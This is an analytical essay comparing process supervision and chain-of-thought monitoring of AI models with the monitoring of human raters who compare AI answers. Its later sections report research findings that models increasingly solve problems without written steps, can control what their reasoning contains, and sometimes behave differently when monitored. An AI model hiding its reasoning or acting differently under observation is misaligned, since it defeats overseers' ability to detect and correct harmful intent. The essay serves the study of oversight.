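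Buyers of preference comparisons are often in the position Ought describes, because close comparisons have no known right answer, so they have good reason to want more than the rater's click. But Ought's argument supports keystroke logs only weakly, because it depends on judging whether each part of the process makes sense, and a reviewer can't judge whether an 11-second pause is a sensible reason to prefer answer A.

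### Steps, keystrokes and stated reasons

A step in a model's reasoning is a statement that can be true or false, and the next step may depend on it. A rater's keystrokes and scrolling are by-products of work, so they can be typical or unusual but not wrong. Records of which words the rater uncovered come a little closer to the rater's thinking, but they don't contain a conclusion either.

The nearest equivalent of a model's step is a reason the rater gives for a choice, or a passage the rater marks as good or bad.

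| | Model's step | Logged behaviour | Rater's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "There are 2 days in a day" | An 11-second pause | "B contains a recipe for a toxic gas" |
| Can it be false? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What a reviewer compares it with | The problem and earlier steps | Other people's behaviour | The two AI answers |
| Main weakness | The model may have reached its answer another way | Good and bad work can look the same | The rater may have chosen for another reason |

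By this comparison, reading a rater's explanation is closer to process supervision than reading a browser log is. But the explanation is also part of what the rater submits, so checking it is an output check under the definition used for raters. "Process" therefore means different things for models and raters, and evidence that process supervision works for models isn't by itself evidence that keystroke monitoring works for raters.

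Like a model's chain of thought, a rater's stated reason can be true and still have played no part in the choice. For example, a rater may click on the longer answer out of habit and then look for something to say in its favour. AI-assisted and deceptive raters can also supply plausible reasons. A log of typing and pasting can help expose AI assistance, so reasons and logs are more useful together.

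### What marking passages costs

Asking annotators for reasons added little time in one study. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed four annotators pairs of long AI answers to difficult questions about a document. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, about 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison.

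CH-Wang and colleagues explain that comparing two answers already requires people to read both closely and work out what is wrong with them, so writing this down adds little time. This is plausible, but 36 extra seconds is very short for the amount of marking. Each answer received about five highlights and 20 ticks, or roughly 50 marks per pair, which would leave less than a second per mark. Annotators must have done much of the marking during time they would otherwise have spent reading or deciding. With only four annotators, differences in individual speed could also have affected the averages.

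The added time could be proportionally larger on short or easy pairs. A rater who needs 40 seconds to choose between the two answers about bleach and vinegar might need another 20 to mark the recipe and tick a reason, which would make the job take 50% longer.

The researchers used the marks to create training data. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each change produced a new pair in which the revised version counted as better. In tests with human judges, a model trained on these pairs scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, while a model trained on the plain comparisons scored 1465. With that gap, the first model should win about 73% of direct comparisons. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the gap of 4 to 247 points, or a win rate between 51% and 81%.

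Marked passages are harder to use as a check on raters. The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47), but hardly at all about which passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues note that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people could highlight different passages and each accept the other's choice. Checking whether highlights match would therefore flag careful people. A reviewer would have to read each passage and judge whether the complaint was fair. This is slower than comparing two raters' choices, but the reviewer can do it without knowing which answer is better overall.

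### Evidence and reward

Developers can use a chain of thought without rewarding it. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a separate AI system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent, so that someone can review or block the action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this can work partly because developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded final answers. The reasoning could therefore include things that would lose the model reward if it put them in its answer.

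Monitoring conflicts with process supervision. Korbak and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, note that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can make that reasoning less informative. The text may improve by the monitor's standards while people learn less from it about how the model reached its decision.

Korbak and colleagues think developers might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved its behaviour and only slightly weakened monitoring. Process supervision might teach models to reason more safely, or make it possible to train them on tasks whose results are hard to judge. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and reports that training explicitly for informative reasoning improved monitoring in several settings, though the researchers haven't yet established how well the gains survive further training. Their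 result suggests that the effect on monitoring depends on whether training rewards reasoning that helps people predict behaviour or reasoning that looks harmless.

The same distinction applies to raters. A log kept to investigate disputes puts little pressure on raters' behaviour, whereas pay tied to measured activity encourages them to produce that activity. But evidence also becomes a kind of reward once decisions depend on it. If a company dismisses raters whose logs look unusual, those who remain will increasingly be people whose logs look normal, whether or not they rate carefully. Korbak and colleagues similarly worry that developers who repeatedly use monitoring to find and fix flaws in training may gradually select for AI models whose reasoning reveals less.

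Ratings can also affect how a model reasons. If raters see a model's chain of thought alongside its answer, that reasoning may influence which answer they prefer. Training on those preferences may then indirectly reward some kinds of reasoning, even though nobody intended it.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may be informative. Models may tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to, and on hard tasks they may have to. The most common type of language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next piece of text, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text it writes, which serves as its working memory.

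Raters, by contrast, can read two answers, compare them and change their minds without pressing a key. Only the final click has to go through the browser. This is probably the most basic reason why keystroke logs contain so little information about judgement, and better logging software won't change that.

Models are becoming more like raters in this respect. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues). In their tests of new models before release, Taylor and colleagues had tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

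One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. Difficulty was estimated as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, up from about six for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). When a model writes no steps, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought has nothing to examine, and process supervision has nothing to label.

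In March 2026, OpenAI published a paper called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But the AISI report found that recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning contains when told to, though they have trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

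In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked both trends to normal development. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out steps, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

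*Monitorability Is Trainable* divides failures of monitoring into three kinds, which also fit raters' logs well. The record may lack the information, as when a rater uses a chatbot on a phone. It may contain the information in a form that is hard to read, such as thousands of raw mouse events. Or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear record, as when a reviewer assumes that everyone who finishes fast has used AI. Better software can help with the second problem and better research with the third, but neither can recover information missing from the log.

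### Where the comparison breaks down

When a developer rewards a step, the training program directly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that similar steps become more likely. A company can influence raters only indirectly, such as by paying, warning, retraining or dismissing them. Raters decide how to respond, and may work more carefully, hide what they do, complain or leave.

Discarding a rater's work is therefore closer to what Lightman and colleagues did than to training. They used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to change the model that wrote them. But rejecting a solution does a developer almost no harm. A system that picks the best of eight attempts throws away seven, many of them good. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when it is easy to ask the model for another attempt. A false alarm about a rater can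 deprive that person of a day's pay or a job, so a check on raters may need to be far more accurate than a check on a model.

Raters can also lose privacy, especially when software monitors their whole computer. A model's chain of thought can contain personal information from a user's prompt, but recording it doesn't intrude on a worker at home.

Raters usually know that someone is monitoring them, because they read a contract or install the software, although companies may keep secret what reviewers look for. Models differ less from raters in this respect than they used to. According to 凤凰网, the AISI report found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. But raters can discuss the rules with each other, object to them and ask for an explanation. Whether raters know about the monitoring is a question of fairness, and knowing may also distort the results.

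A developer can also run the same model on the same item as often as necessary, with no memory of earlier runs. If the model writes "there are 2 days in a day" in about one run out of ten, the developer can estimate that rate from 200 runs with a standard error of about two percentage points. A rater gives one answer, or two if the buyer repeats the item, and may remember the first when giving the second.

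Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's reasoning matters to its answer by changing one step and seeing whether the final answer changes. A buyer can't edit a rater's thoughts in the middle of a decision, but could edit the material being rated. If a rater says they rejected answer B because of the recipe, the buyer could remove the recipe and show the pair again later. If the rater now prefers B, that is some evidence that the recipe mattered. If they still reject it, they may have had other reasons. The rewritten passages in CH-Wang and colleagues' study would make such a test fairly easy to set up.
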